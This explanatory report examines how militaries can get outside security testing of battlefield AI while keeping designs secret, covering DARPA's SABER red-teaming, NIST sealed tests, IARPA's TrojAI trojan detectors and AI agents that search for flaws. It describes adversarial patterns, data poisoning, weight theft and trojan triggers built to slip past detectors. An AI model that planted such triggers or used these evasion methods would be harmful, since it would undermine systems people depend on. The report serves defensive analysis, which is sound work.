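Surveillance drones are a more ambiguous case. In 2008 and 2009, American troops in Iraq found laptops on which militants had recorded live video from Predator drones with software that cost about $26. The video was unencrypted. American officials had known of this weakness since the 1990s but assumed that local enemies would not know how to exploit it. The weakness was not entirely secret, since a British satellite enthusiast had announced in 2002 that he could watch similar video from NATO surveillance flights. His announcement may have helped the militants, or they may have found the signals by scanning satellite channels themselves. The announcement also gave the Pentagon six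 years to encrypt the video before troops found the first recordings.

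## What do outside researchers with security clearances add?

In the missile-defense dispute, the outside critic lacked data and the official reviewers depended on government funding. Outside testers with security clearances might have both a critic's independence and an insider's access. The five experts who reviewed Skipjack in 1993 came fairly close to having both, and the Pentagon is now trying something similar with battlefield AI.

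DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, runs a program called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), researchers have fooled AI systems mostly in laboratories, where they control the data and can look inside the model. It is unclear how well the same attacks would work in combat, where a printed pattern has to fool the AI despite glare, bad weather and a moving camera.

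### The vehicle, the drone and the score

DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), describes two nine-month exercises. In the first, a red team tries to slow a driverless ground vehicle as it navigates cross-country. The vehicle will probably carry ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite positioning, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. In the second, the red team tries to make a small rotary-wing drone fail at missions such as reconnaissance or a strike. Each exercise includes four experiments lasting at least seven days each.

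The red team is allowed to put printed patterns in the vehicle's path, interfere with its sensors, slip bad examples into its training data, or break into its computer and steal the model weights. It is not allowed to just hack the steering, because DARPA wants attacks that work through the AI.

Several companies develop the attacks, and one of them combines everyone's tools into a kit. A government team plans the exercises and carries out the attacks. The targets come from existing research projects rather than weapons in service, though DARPA's *SABER* says the program focuses on systems that could be deployed within one to three years. Repairs are cheaper at that stage, but the results will not directly show how vulnerable today's weapons are.

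In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages the program, gives its hypothesis that a red team with the latest techniques can assess battlefield AI more effectively than a team without them. The hypothesis is about tools, but the exercises also roughly test what outsiders add, because the government team uses only existing tools in the first experiment and gets the companies' tools in the second. DARPA wants the red team's final score to be 40% above the first result. Some of any improvement will come from practice, however, because the team attacks the same vehicle four times, and DARPA has not described a comparison team that keeps the old tools, which would help show how much.

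The score is

R = 1/(θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the θs are weights that add up to 1. Suppose the vehicle averages 20 kilometers per hour normally and 8 under attack, so P = 0.4. With T = 0.5, C = 0.3 and weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the weighted sum is also 0.4, and the score is 1/0.4, or 2.5. If the red team cut T to 0.2 and C to 0.14, it would raise the score by 40% without slowing the vehicle further. Cheaper and faster attacks matter in a war, but no one can tell from the final score alone whether the red team found worse flaws.

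### A chance to measure what secrecy is worth

In its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA tells possible bidders that the exercises will compare white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. Gray-box testers get part of the design. The FAQ does not define hidden-box access, but DARPA used the term in reply to a question about "no box", so these testers can probably neither look inside the system nor submit trial inputs, like an enemy who has never captured the vehicle.

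This comparison could give an estimate of the difficulty factor λ, on which most of the argument about secrecy depends. If white-box testers need 40 hours to find a way to halve the vehicle's speed and hidden-box testers need 200, λ is 5. At that value, bringing in cleared testers in the earlier example was worthwhile up to a 25% chance of a leak. If hidden-box testers need 800 hours, λ is 20 and the limit falls to about 5%.

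Testing at levels of access between hidden-box and white-box could show which secrets matter most. If testers who know the network's design but not its weights do no better than hidden-box testers, the army could discuss the design fairly freely and guard the weights. If they do almost as well as white-box testers, hiding the weights alone achieves little.

Measuring the value of access reliably will be difficult. A team that has already attacked the vehicle with full access cannot forget what it learned, so the hidden-box runs need either different people or a different vehicle. DARPA plans to form its contractors and government staff into one red team, whose tools will improve from one experiment to the next. If the white-box runs come last, the better tools will make access look more valuable than it is.

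The call for proposals also says that the red team will receive no passwords or weights before an attack, and that the call takes precedence over DARPA's other documents. DARPA may have changed its mind by the time it answered the bidders, or it may mean that the team gets white-box access only by stealing the weights. If the team has to steal them, the hours it spends doing so should count toward the white-box total, because a real enemy would have to spend them too.

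### Three contracts and no public results

DARPA has awarded at least three contracts. Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million in February 2026, according to BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). BAE Systems received $3.9 million the same month, and HigherGov's *HR001126CE030* (2026) records 51 bids. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company in New York State, announced a $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. There may be others, because Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported that more were possible.

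HigherGov estimates that the BAE contract pays for about nine full-time staff. At the same cost per person, the three contracts would support about 29. If all 29 attended every experiment and worked ten-hour days, they would spend roughly 8,000 hours with each test system, about four times the insider testing in the earlier example. Much of that time will go into setting up equipment.

DARPA planned to start in November 2025, but the known contracts run from February 2026 or later. With that later start, its schedule would put the ground-vehicle exercise between about June 2026 and February 2027 and the drone exercise after that. Three of the eight experiments may therefore be over. No results from any of them seem to be public as of early December 2026, so there is no public evidence yet that SABER's red team finds flaws the builders missed.

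### Whom the rules leave out

SABER's Secret classification alone excludes most university groups. The lead organization on each bid had to be American, be able to store Secret material before the award, and have at least three managers who were citizens with Secret clearances. Someone who asked DARPA about secure facilities for more sensitive work noted that getting a new one approved could take over six months. A computer science department that had never done classified work could not realistically have prepared its own bid in the eight weeks DARPA allowed. It could join another organization's bid, but none of the three known lead contractors is a university.

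Everyone who attends the exercises needs a clearance too. DARPA told bidders that a citizen without one might do some unclassified research between exercises but would find it hard to take part fully. Such a person could design a pattern but would not be at the exercise to see it fail and work out why.

Foreign organizations and individuals cannot participate. DARPA makes a limited exception for permanent residents, who may do unclassified work for an American organization if it keeps them away from everything restricted. Students on temporary visas do not qualify, and National Science Foundation surveys show that temporary visa holders earn more than half of American doctorates in computer science. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of those working at American institutions, 37% had earned their first degree in the United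 States and 38% in China. Some of those with Chinese degrees have since become citizens, so these figures do not show exactly how many people the rule excludes, but it probably excludes a large share of the people who publish the best attacks.

There is no public count of people with security clearances who can attack a neural network. About four million Americans were eligible for access to classified information in the late 2010s, but most were soldiers, administrators, mechanics and engineers in other fields. Many AI red-teamers now work on chatbots, while SABER's targets use models that classify what their sensors detect. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that industry was not focused on attacking this older kind of machine learning in battlefield systems.

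Still, Bastian was "blown away" by the number of early proposals, and 51 bids are plenty for a program with a few contracts. The shortage would matter more if the Pentagon wanted this kind of testing for every AI system it buys. DARPA hopes an automated agent will eventually help by studying a target and recommending which attacks to try.

Researchers on the program need DARPA's approval before they publish, because DARPA considers the work likely to reveal how military systems perform. A young academic who needs publications to get a permanent job takes a serious risk by spending two years on work that may never appear. The rule also affects colleagues, because research with publication limits generally loses the exemption from export controls that covers open university research. The university then has to check the nationality of everyone who handles the technical data, even when the data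 is unclassified. Some universities refuse such work on principle. MIT keeps classified research off its main campus and does it at Lincoln Laboratory.

The review also slows the spread of findings. When outsiders broke defenses in 2018, the whole field learned from it. If SABER's team discovers an equally common mistake in how engineers protect driverless vehicles, builders outside the program may not hear about it.

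A bidder asked whether a crowd of remote testers could contribute if only cleared people carried out the attacks. DARPA replied that red-teaming would happen on site, "making distributed operations tough". Working on site makes sense for attacks on a physical vehicle, but it means DARPA must guess in advance which skills will matter, which can be hard. The attack that broke the encryption scheme SIKE, for example, used a theorem from a neighboring field.

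SABER is not meant to fix the weaknesses it finds. DARPA told bidders it was "not interested in defense", though the red team will give feedback to the systems' owners. This narrow task means the red team has no repairs of its own to defend. But a team that knows exactly why an attack worked is often the best judge of whether a repair would stop it, as with the F-15's data station. SABER's repeated experiments could test any repairs the owners make between visits.

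### Laboratories with permanent access

The government already has many cleared researchers in laboratories that are neither ordinary contractors nor government offices. Some are university-run laboratories, such as the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which employs more than 8,000 people. Others are federally funded research centers, such as Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The institute set up a team in 2023 to respond to AI security incidents. DARPA expected to draw on both kinds of laboratory for SABER's government team and strongly discouraged them from bidding as contractors.

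These laboratories avoid several problems that come with short contracts. Their staff have clearances and secure computers, and they can follow a weapon for years. They usually stay out of production, so they have less reason to protect a product. But they depend on the agencies whose systems they judge, and two of the missile-defense reviewers who left out the sensor's problems came from Lincoln Laboratory.

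JASON, a group of a few dozen cleared academics who spend part of each summer on government studies, has more independence because it chooses its own new members. In an unclassified 2017 report, it doubted that engineers could verify neural networks the way they verify other software. Its independence has put its funding at risk. DARPA ended its support in 2002 after JASON refused to admit people the agency had picked, and the Pentagon let JASON's main contract lapse in 2019. Other offices took over as sponsors both times. A group like this can risk annoying one sponsor if it has several, but it writes studies rather than spending weeks attacking equipment.

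### The hackathon that has not appeared

In July 2025 the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* proposed a more open approach. It recommended that the Pentagon and several civilian agencies hold a hackathon in which people from American universities would test AI systems for weaknesses. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* compared the idea to Hack the Pentagon and noted that the plan does not order any of the actions it recommends.

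The agencies do not seem to have announced such an event in the 16 months since. In 2026 the Army held an event with a similar name, Operation Jailbreak, but its aim was to get autonomous machines to communicate with each other. *US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused on autonomy* (Ceder, 2026) describes how defense companies hacked into each other's machines to connect them. The companies may well have found security flaws along the way, but academics were not the testers.

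A neighboring recommendation in the plan has made more progress. DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation have set up AI Forge, a university research program on how to understand AI systems, control them and make them robust against attack. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) says eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies helped choose its research problems at a workshop in January 2026. Universities are to get access to the companies' models and large computers. EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative* (2026) says they are also expected to share what they invent with other participants, preferably as open source.

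AI Forge turns the Pentagon's difficulties into general problems that researchers can study in the open, without access to secret systems, much as DARPA's earlier GARD program produced public tools. This avoids most of SABER's restrictions, but researchers won't find flaws specific to a particular drone this way. It is also too early to judge the results. GovSignals' undated page *About AI Forge* lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes.

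### When the tester's knowledge is the secret

Government tests of commercial chatbots for nuclear knowledge reverse the usual arrangement, because the company can show its model to almost anyone, but only people with clearances know which answers would help someone build a bomb. American law treats nuclear weapon design information as secret no matter who produces it, so a company cannot hire physicists to write the correct answers and check the model's answers against them.

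In 2024 Anthropic let the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, test one of its models in a classified setting. The agency's experts could judge whether an answer was dangerous without explaining why to people without clearances. They later gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that was safe to share. In August 2025 the company reported that it had used the list to build a filter that distinguished worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests. OpenAI used only unclassified questions when it tested its o1 model, and acknowledged that a full assessment would need classified information.

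Outsiders cannot check how well the warning signs cover the real secrets, so they have to trust the agency. The method could still be useful for the drone. Suppose cleared testers find a pattern that hides trucks from the recognizer, which was built from a public model whose developers have no clearances. The testers could run each new version of that model against the pattern in a secure room and tell the developers only the score. The developers could then try to improve the score without seeing the pattern. They would make slower progress than if they knew what was wrong, but faster progress than with no feedback.

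### Would the testers leak?

People with clearances sometimes betray secrets. A 2017 study by the Pentagon's personnel security researchers counted 209 Americans known to have committed espionage or related crimes between 1947 and 2015, about three a year. A few million people hold clearances at any time, so the rate is roughly one in a million each year. At that rate, a team of 50 testers would have about a 0.01% chance of including a spy during a two-year program. Even if undetected cases were 100 times as common as known ones, the chance would be only about 1%, and cleared testing would still be worthwhile unless λ is about 100 or more.

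The average probably understates the danger from people who find flaws for a living, because they have more to sell. In October 2025, Peter Williams pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight secret hacking tools and selling them to a Russian broker. He had been general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the defense company L3Harris that makes such tools for the United States and its allies. The NSA lost a collection of attack tools to a group called the Shadow Brokers, which began publishing them in 2016. In 2017, other attackers used one of the tools to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers in hospitals and companies around the world.

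SABER's kit will be a collection of this kind. DARPA wants attacks that work on many systems, so an enemy who stole the kit would get a head start against American vehicles that the red team never tested. The risk of theft is a stronger objection than the possible loss of one design, because the kit would not exist without the program.

An enemy may not need a disloyal tester if it can hack a contractor's network. In 2018 Chinese government hackers took 614 gigabytes of sensitive data, including plans for a new anti-ship missile, from a Navy contractor's unclassified network. SABER's contractors work at their own sites between exercises, so every additional company gives hackers another network to break into. DARPA reduces the risk by requiring accredited computers for the Secret work, but this does not protect the unclassified work. It could reduce the risk further by storing the most effective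 attacks only on the network it provides at the exercises.

### Who hears about the findings

A clearance does not make its holder independent. The sponsor decides who has a need to know and can deny access even to cleared investigators, as happened to MIT's. In SABER, DARPA picks the testers, supplies the targets from government research projects, and decides what anyone may publish. Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems also sell weapons to the Pentagon, so they might hesitate to embarrass an important customer or show rivals how to attack a system like their own.

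SABER's scoring counters this problem, because DARPA measures success by how much damage the red team does. Nichols Research had no such incentive when it tested the missile-defense software. DARPA also does not buy weapons in large numbers, so it has less to lose from a bad result than an office about to order a thousand drones. That protection may weaken if such offices later hire their own red teams to use SABER's kit.

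Even if cleared researchers report a flaw honestly, the finding may stay inside the program. DARPA's answers to bidders allow for attacks on enemy drones as well as tests of American ones. If the red team finds a pattern that blinds both American and enemy drones, the Pentagon has a reason to tell as few people as possible, because a public warning would also help the enemy fix its drones. As with differential cryptanalysis, designers who don't know about the flaw would keep building vulnerable systems.

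DARPA has planned some ways to share findings. It names the Pentagon's operational test office, Cyber Command and an Army office that simulates threats as likely users of the methods. Bastian's plan also calls for the experiments to inform researchers outside the red team, and it marks "tear lines" between its more and less restricted parts. In an intelligence report, the text below a tear line leaves out the secrets so that more people can read it. Such a summary for the ground vehicle might warn that low sun and reflective sheets together confuse the cameras, but leave out the exact pattern. Builders of other vehicles could then test for the weakness. An enemy who obtained the summary would learn where to start looking, but would still have to do most of the work of developing an attack.

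## Can a system be tested well without showing outsiders its design?

Most people who could find flaws in military AI will never hold a security clearance, but an army can get some of their help without revealing its designs. It can send a sealed copy of a system to an independent laboratory, run outsiders' test tools on it in private, or publish a stand-in for outsiders to attack. It can also have an AI model, rather than outsiders, search for flaws inside a closed network.

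### Sealed face recognition tests

Face recognition has the longest record of independent testing of any surveillance AI. For more than two decades, vendors have sent NIST their algorithms as compiled programs, which a computer can run but people cannot easily read, so the vendors can keep their designs secret. NIST runs each program on photographs it keeps secret from the vendor and publishes the error rates.

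In one test, programs judge whether two photographs show the same person. NIST sets each program so that it wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, then counts how often it fails to match two photographs of the same person. Biometric Update reported in March 2026 that a program from the company Iris ID failed 1.08% of the time on border photographs, which put it 112th among more than 350 programs.

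A buyer can use these rates to predict how a camera will perform. Suppose a checkpoint compares 5,000 passers-by a day with a list of 10,000 wanted people. That makes 50 million comparisons, so one false match in a million means about 50 false alarms a day. But a 2019 NIST study of nearly 200 algorithms, tested on more than 18 million photographs, found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for some ethnic groups than for others. At ten times the rate, the checkpoint would have about 500 false alarms a day, so an army that tuned the system on its own soldiers could get far more false alarms abroad than it expected.

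NIST's tests with face masks led vendors to improve their programs. In July 2020 NIST drew masks digitally onto its photographs and reran programs written before the pandemic. The best programs failed on about 0.3% of unmasked faces and about 5% of masked ones, and some otherwise competent programs failed on up to half of the masked faces. By December, vendors had submitted new versions, a few of which made only a tenth as many errors as their predecessors. The vendors did this without ever seeing the test photographs, because they only needed to know that masks were the problem.

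Hidden photographs lose some of their value if vendors can test against them too often, because vendors learn a little about the photographs from each score. According to its *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), NIST accepts at most one submission every four months in its main tests. In a 2018 test of searches through large photo collections, NIST also gave developers technical feedback between three rounds. The best program that year failed in 0.2% of searches, compared with about 4% in 2014. NIST believes its public tests have helped bring about such improvements, but vendors' adoption of neural networks in the same years probably mattered more.

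Vendors enter NIST's face recognition tests partly because good rankings help them sell. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* describes a program that rose from 289th to 178th in one category in January 2026. In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) advertised its result in the latest search test. The builder of a classified recognizer could not advertise its ranking, so an army would have to require such a test in the contract.

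### Faces meant to deceive

Ordinary accuracy tests barely measure how well a system resists deliberate deception, because they mostly use photographs of people who were not trying to fool the system. A program can rank first on border photographs and still accept a printed picture of someone else's face.

NIST tests deception separately. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) tested whether 82 prototype programs from 45 developers could detect someone trying to impersonate another person or avoid recognition. Many developers' programs were good at detecting printed photographs, pictures replayed on a screen, and flexible silicone masks, but some other tricks produced high error rates in every program.

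ID Tech Wire noted that NIST used nine types of attack and did not fully describe all of them. Leaving out the details keeps attackers from using the results to choose the best disguise, but a developer whose program fails on an undisclosed type has to guess what to fix.

Even this test covers only part of what an enemy could do. NIST used archived pictures and videos, so nobody could adjust a disguise after it failed. All the tricks were already public, and none was designed to fool a particular program. As with defenses for neural networks, a program that passes such a test may fail against an attacker who adapts to it. The test is still useful because most attackers will start with something simple. Evtimov and colleagues concluded from their review of deployed systems that unsophisticated attacks were more likely than computed ones and just as hard to stop.

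### Detectors that travel to the model

Sealed scoring can't reveal a flaw that appears only in response to a secret signal. Suppose someone tampers with the drone's training data so that the recognizer ignores any truck with a small yellow star on its roof. The recognizer would still do well on ordinary test images, because none contains the star. Researchers call this kind of hidden behavior a trojan, and the star is its trigger.

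IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, ran a program called TrojAI to find trojans in finished models. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the test team trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, and divided them into rounds by task. Two rounds, with 918 models in total, used object detectors like the drone's. In each round the team published some models for practice and hid the others.

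Outside researchers wrote programs to detect trojans and uploaded them to NIST. NIST ran each program on the hidden models, on a machine with no network connection, and posted its score on a public website. IARPA wanted tools that work automatically, so the researchers never received the hidden models, which they could have checked for trojans by hand.

An army could use the same arrangement with real models by running the detectors that did best in public on the drone's classified weights in a secure room. The researchers who wrote the detectors would learn nothing about the drone. TrojAI required its official entries to include a way to retrain the detector on a new set of models. The army would need to do this retraining because a detector usually has to be trained on clean and tampered models similar to the one it will check.

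Two methods worked best. Weight analysis checks the model's weights for statistical oddities. It is fast but less reliable in large models. Trigger inversion works backward from the model to reconstruct an input that sets off the hidden behavior. It needs much more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from one team, which is a good reason to invite more than one group of outsiders.

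But the scores could be misleading. TrojAI scored a detector by the chance that it would rate a tampered model as more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a 2024 round on language models, four teams scored 1. The test team then tried their detectors on 12 other models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, and the worst score fell to about 0.5. Scores in an earlier round on question answering dropped much less, most by under 0.05.

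Hiding the test models prevents teams from memorizing the answers, but it does not help if the hidden models are all of one kind. An enemy who knew how the army screened its models could plant a trigger that works only 80% of the time, and most of the marked trucks would still escape detection.

False alarms were another persistent problem. Some clean models learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating grass with cows, and a detector can wrongly flag these as trojans. False alarms matter more outside the laboratory, where tampering is presumably rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of tampered models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In TrojAI, where half the models were tampered with, nine flags in ten would be correct. If only one in 100 of an army's models were tampered with, only one flag in 12 would be correct. A false alarm can still be worth investigating, because an enemy may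 be able to exploit an accidental shortcut too.

Reese and colleagues also found that nobody can yet be certain of removing a trojan without harming the model. An army that finds one should probably discard the model and train another from data it trusts. If it finds none, it still can't be sure the model is clean, because cryptographers proved in 2022 that, under standard assumptions, a builder can plant a trojan that no practical test of inputs and outputs will reveal.

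### Attacking a stand-in

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program avoided secrets by working on public models and data. In 2021 its researchers released free tools, including a library of attacks and defenses and a tool that runs them against each other under repeatable conditions. They also released more than 1,000 photographs of printed patterns placed in real scenes, and a course from Google in which students practice on defenses with known weaknesses.

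An army could let outsiders attack a stand-in for its drone's recognizer, built from public overhead images. In 2018 the Pentagon's innovation unit and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency published xView, a collection of satellite images with about a million labeled objects, including several kinds of truck. The army could train the stand-in on these images and publish its weights, which would give outsiders white-box access to it, while keeping the real recognizer's weights secret. Researchers at the University of Adelaide have shown that printed patterns on or beside cars can make a detector miss many of the cars in overhead images.

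As with any transfer attack, a pattern that fools the stand-in may fail on the real recognizer, especially if the two differ a lot. The army should therefore test each pattern privately on the real recognizer. If outsiders submit 200 patterns and 20 work, the army has found 20 attacks without showing them its design.

The stand-in lacks the drone's camera and the code around the recognizer, so it will not have every flaw the drone has. Evtimov and colleagues found that when one model fails to stop an invalid input, the models after it behave unpredictably, which can also help an attacker find out how the system works. Outsiders who can attack only one model will never see this kind of failure. A defense that works on the stand-in may also fail on the drone, so success on the stand-in is weaker evidence than failure.

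Publishing the patterns would give the enemy the same 200 leads, but it would not know which 20 work without driving trucks under the drones. The army can check them all on a computer first and repaint the promising ones for a field test. This advantage is useful only if the army can retrain the recognizer, add a second sensor or warn its operators before the enemy finishes its own trials. Otherwise, the army should ask for the patterns privately and delay publication.

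The army also has to choose how closely the stand-in should resemble the drone. A closer copy will share more of the drone's flaws, so the army will learn more from testing it, but it will also be a better surrogate model for the enemy. Even the reward rules could leak information. If the army paid only for patterns that fooled the real recognizer, each winner would learn that their pattern worked. The army could avoid this by paying for patterns that fool the stand-in.

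GARD's general tools are a much smaller risk than a close copy of the drone, because foreign laboratories can read the same research papers and write similar tools. GARD's tools mainly save time for everyone, including armies that would otherwise test their recognizers badly.

### AI that searches inside the network

An AI model can examine secret code without a clearance, provided it runs on computers that are cut off from the outside. In June 2026 an American official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model had found flaws in highly secure government systems within hours. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* reports that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies ran the test together. Senator Mark Warner said that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems", but the official cautioned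 that finding flaws within hours did not mean exploiting them that quickly. The Next Web (2026) noted that the account came from one unnamed official and that the test was not an intrusion from outside.

The number and severity of the flaws are not public. But cleared experts had presumably been protecting these systems for years, so the result suggests that restricting who could examine them left much undiscovered. Mythos had already found thousands of unknown flaws in ordinary software, one of them 27 years old.

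The Army is trying automated checks on a much larger scale. Its Project Gatekeeper went live on October 23, 2026. Companies upload their code to isolated areas, and the system tests it against the Army's security requirements. Mitchell (2026), in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*, reports that the Army wants to give companies an answer within minutes instead of the usual months. The Army plans to add leading AI models but has not named them. Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, said the Army did not have enough people to examine every product, according to GovCIO Media's *Army is Launching AI-Powered, Commercial-Facing DevSecOps Platform*.

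The Army needs to review software quickly because there is so much of it. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that the Army's new battlefield command platform alone combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. The Army scans and reviews each application before use. When a vendor supplies only compiled software, an analyst can take weeks to check one file for malicious code. The U.S. Army's *CECOM ASIC hosts Summer 2026 System Security Engineering Forum* describes Dyadikos, a tool that uses machine learning to check such files quickly.

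Gatekeeper runs on the Army's unclassified network, so it can't check the drone's classified software unless the Army builds a separate version. Members of the public will also soon be able to use it by logging in with an ordinary government account. A hostile company could then keep changing and re-uploading malicious code until it passes. NIST's four-month limit makes such trial and error very slow, but a similar limit would defeat Gatekeeper's purpose.

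### Bugs in the code and patterns on the truck

A code scan might find that a damaged video frame crashes the drone's software, but it would not find a painted pattern that hides trucks, because there the code is working as the programmers intended. The weakness is in the learned weights, and a tester has to run the recognizer on altered images to find it.

AI agents can do some of this work too. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the research papers and code for 75 defended image recognizers and asked them to write attacks. Google's course, released by GARD, supplied 24 of these, and the other 51 were researchers' original, often messy code. The best agent broke 21% of the original ones. In a later version of the study (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), a combination of several agents broke 37% of the original ones and 87% of the course exercises.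 No newer scores seem to be public, but AI models have improved so much since then that current ones would probably do far better.

This task suits automation because a program can measure success by counting how many altered images the recognizer gets wrong. Inside a closed network, an agent with the drone's weights could try thousands of attacks overnight without showing outsiders the results. But the benchmark tested digital changes to images. To test a pattern physically, someone still has to paint it on a truck and fly the drone over it at different times of day.

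The Army has begun to examine the behavior of AI systems as well as their code. CDO Magazine's *US Army Awards Contract to Develop AI Risk-Detection Software for Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a $6.3 million contract for software called GUARD, which will evaluate autonomous systems for unpredictable behavior. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the software is meant to produce "risk profiles" of AI. GUARD would be well suited to testing a drone that behaves unpredictably in fog, but a pattern designed by an enemy is harder to test for because the enemy will look for inputs that the evaluation left out.

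### When both sides automate

An enemy can use similar tools. In a June letter to the American government, more than 100 security experts said that Anthropic's models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that many of the experts regularly used other models, including open ones. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that a leading AI model can now carry out every stage of an attack on a real network by itself, and that Chinese models also have meaningful offensive abilities. Booz Allen stands to gain from this warning because it sells cyber defense to the government, but the experts' letter supports the same conclusion.

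Anderson's formula gives a rough idea of who benefits. Suppose insiders have tested the drone's ordinary code for t hours, and AI then makes both sides search m times faster. The enemy's discovery rate immediately rises from K/(λt) to mK/(λt). If the army runs the same tools for s hours and repairs everything they find, the rate becomes

mK / (λ(t + ms)).

This equals the original rate when s = t(m − 1)/m, which is always less than t. With t = 2,000 hours, the army needs at most 2,000 hours of searching, or 83 days around the clock, to be as safe as it was before either side had the tools. After that it is safer than before. This holds for any speed-up, as long as both sides get the same one.

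The calculation makes early searching very valuable, because the enemy has the advantage until the army catches up. An army can avoid that period by running the tools before it fields the drone. If repairs take months, as they do for some weapons, the enemy keeps its advantage longer. The formula doesn't apply to the recognizer, which is much harder to repair.

AI may also reduce the protection that secrecy gives to code. A tool that reads compiled files quickly helps an army check its suppliers, but an enemy could use a similar tool on the software from a crashed drone. In the formula, λ would fall, because lacking the original source code would delay the enemy less.

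Automated search tools miss some kinds of vulnerability, and an army that relies on one tool will miss the same kinds everywhere. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that when many systems share a structure, an attack that evades one tends to evade the rest. Using several unrelated models and keeping some human testers would each reduce this problem.

An AI that can find and exploit flaws for the army is itself a target, because it could do the same for anyone who took control of it. Harper (2026), in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*, quotes an Army official making a similar point about agents meant to defend the service's networks: "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed". An AI searching the drone's code and weights for flaws would also hold a list of the drone's unrepaired flaws.

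### The drone under each arrangement

The four arrangements reveal different things about the drone and catch mostly different flaws.

| Arrangement | What outsiders learn about the drone | What it could catch | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed scoring | Its error rates, if the army publishes them | Trucks missed at dusk, in snow or under ordinary netting, and simple tricks the testers have photographed | Patterns designed for this recognizer, trojans, and most code bugs |
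| Outsiders' trojan detectors, run in private | Almost nothing | A planted trigger similar to those in earlier tests | Unfamiliar triggers and most code bugs |
| Public stand-in | Its general task, and more if the stand-in is a close copy | Patterns that also work on the real recognizer, and badly designed defenses | Flaws in the real weights, the camera and the surrounding code |
| AI search in a closed network | Nothing, unless the tool or its findings leak | Code bugs and, with access to the weights, digital patterns | Whatever the AI overlooks, and effects that appear only outdoors |

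The AI search of the code is the easiest place to start, since programmers can repair most of what it finds. Sealed scoring is also easy if the army already has a large collection of labeled images, and it lets the army compare competing recognizers before buying one. The trojan detectors matter most if the builder started from a public model or used data from the internet, since a stranger could have planted a trigger in either. A stand-in takes more effort, but it is the only one of the four methods that lets people without clearances invent new attacks.

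A paint pattern that fools only this recognizer, through this camera and in real sunlight, could get past all of them. An AI with the recognizer's weights might design something close to it, but only a field test would show whether it works. Someone has to paint a truck, fly the drone over it, and keep changing the paint, and if the drone is classified, that person needs a security clearance.
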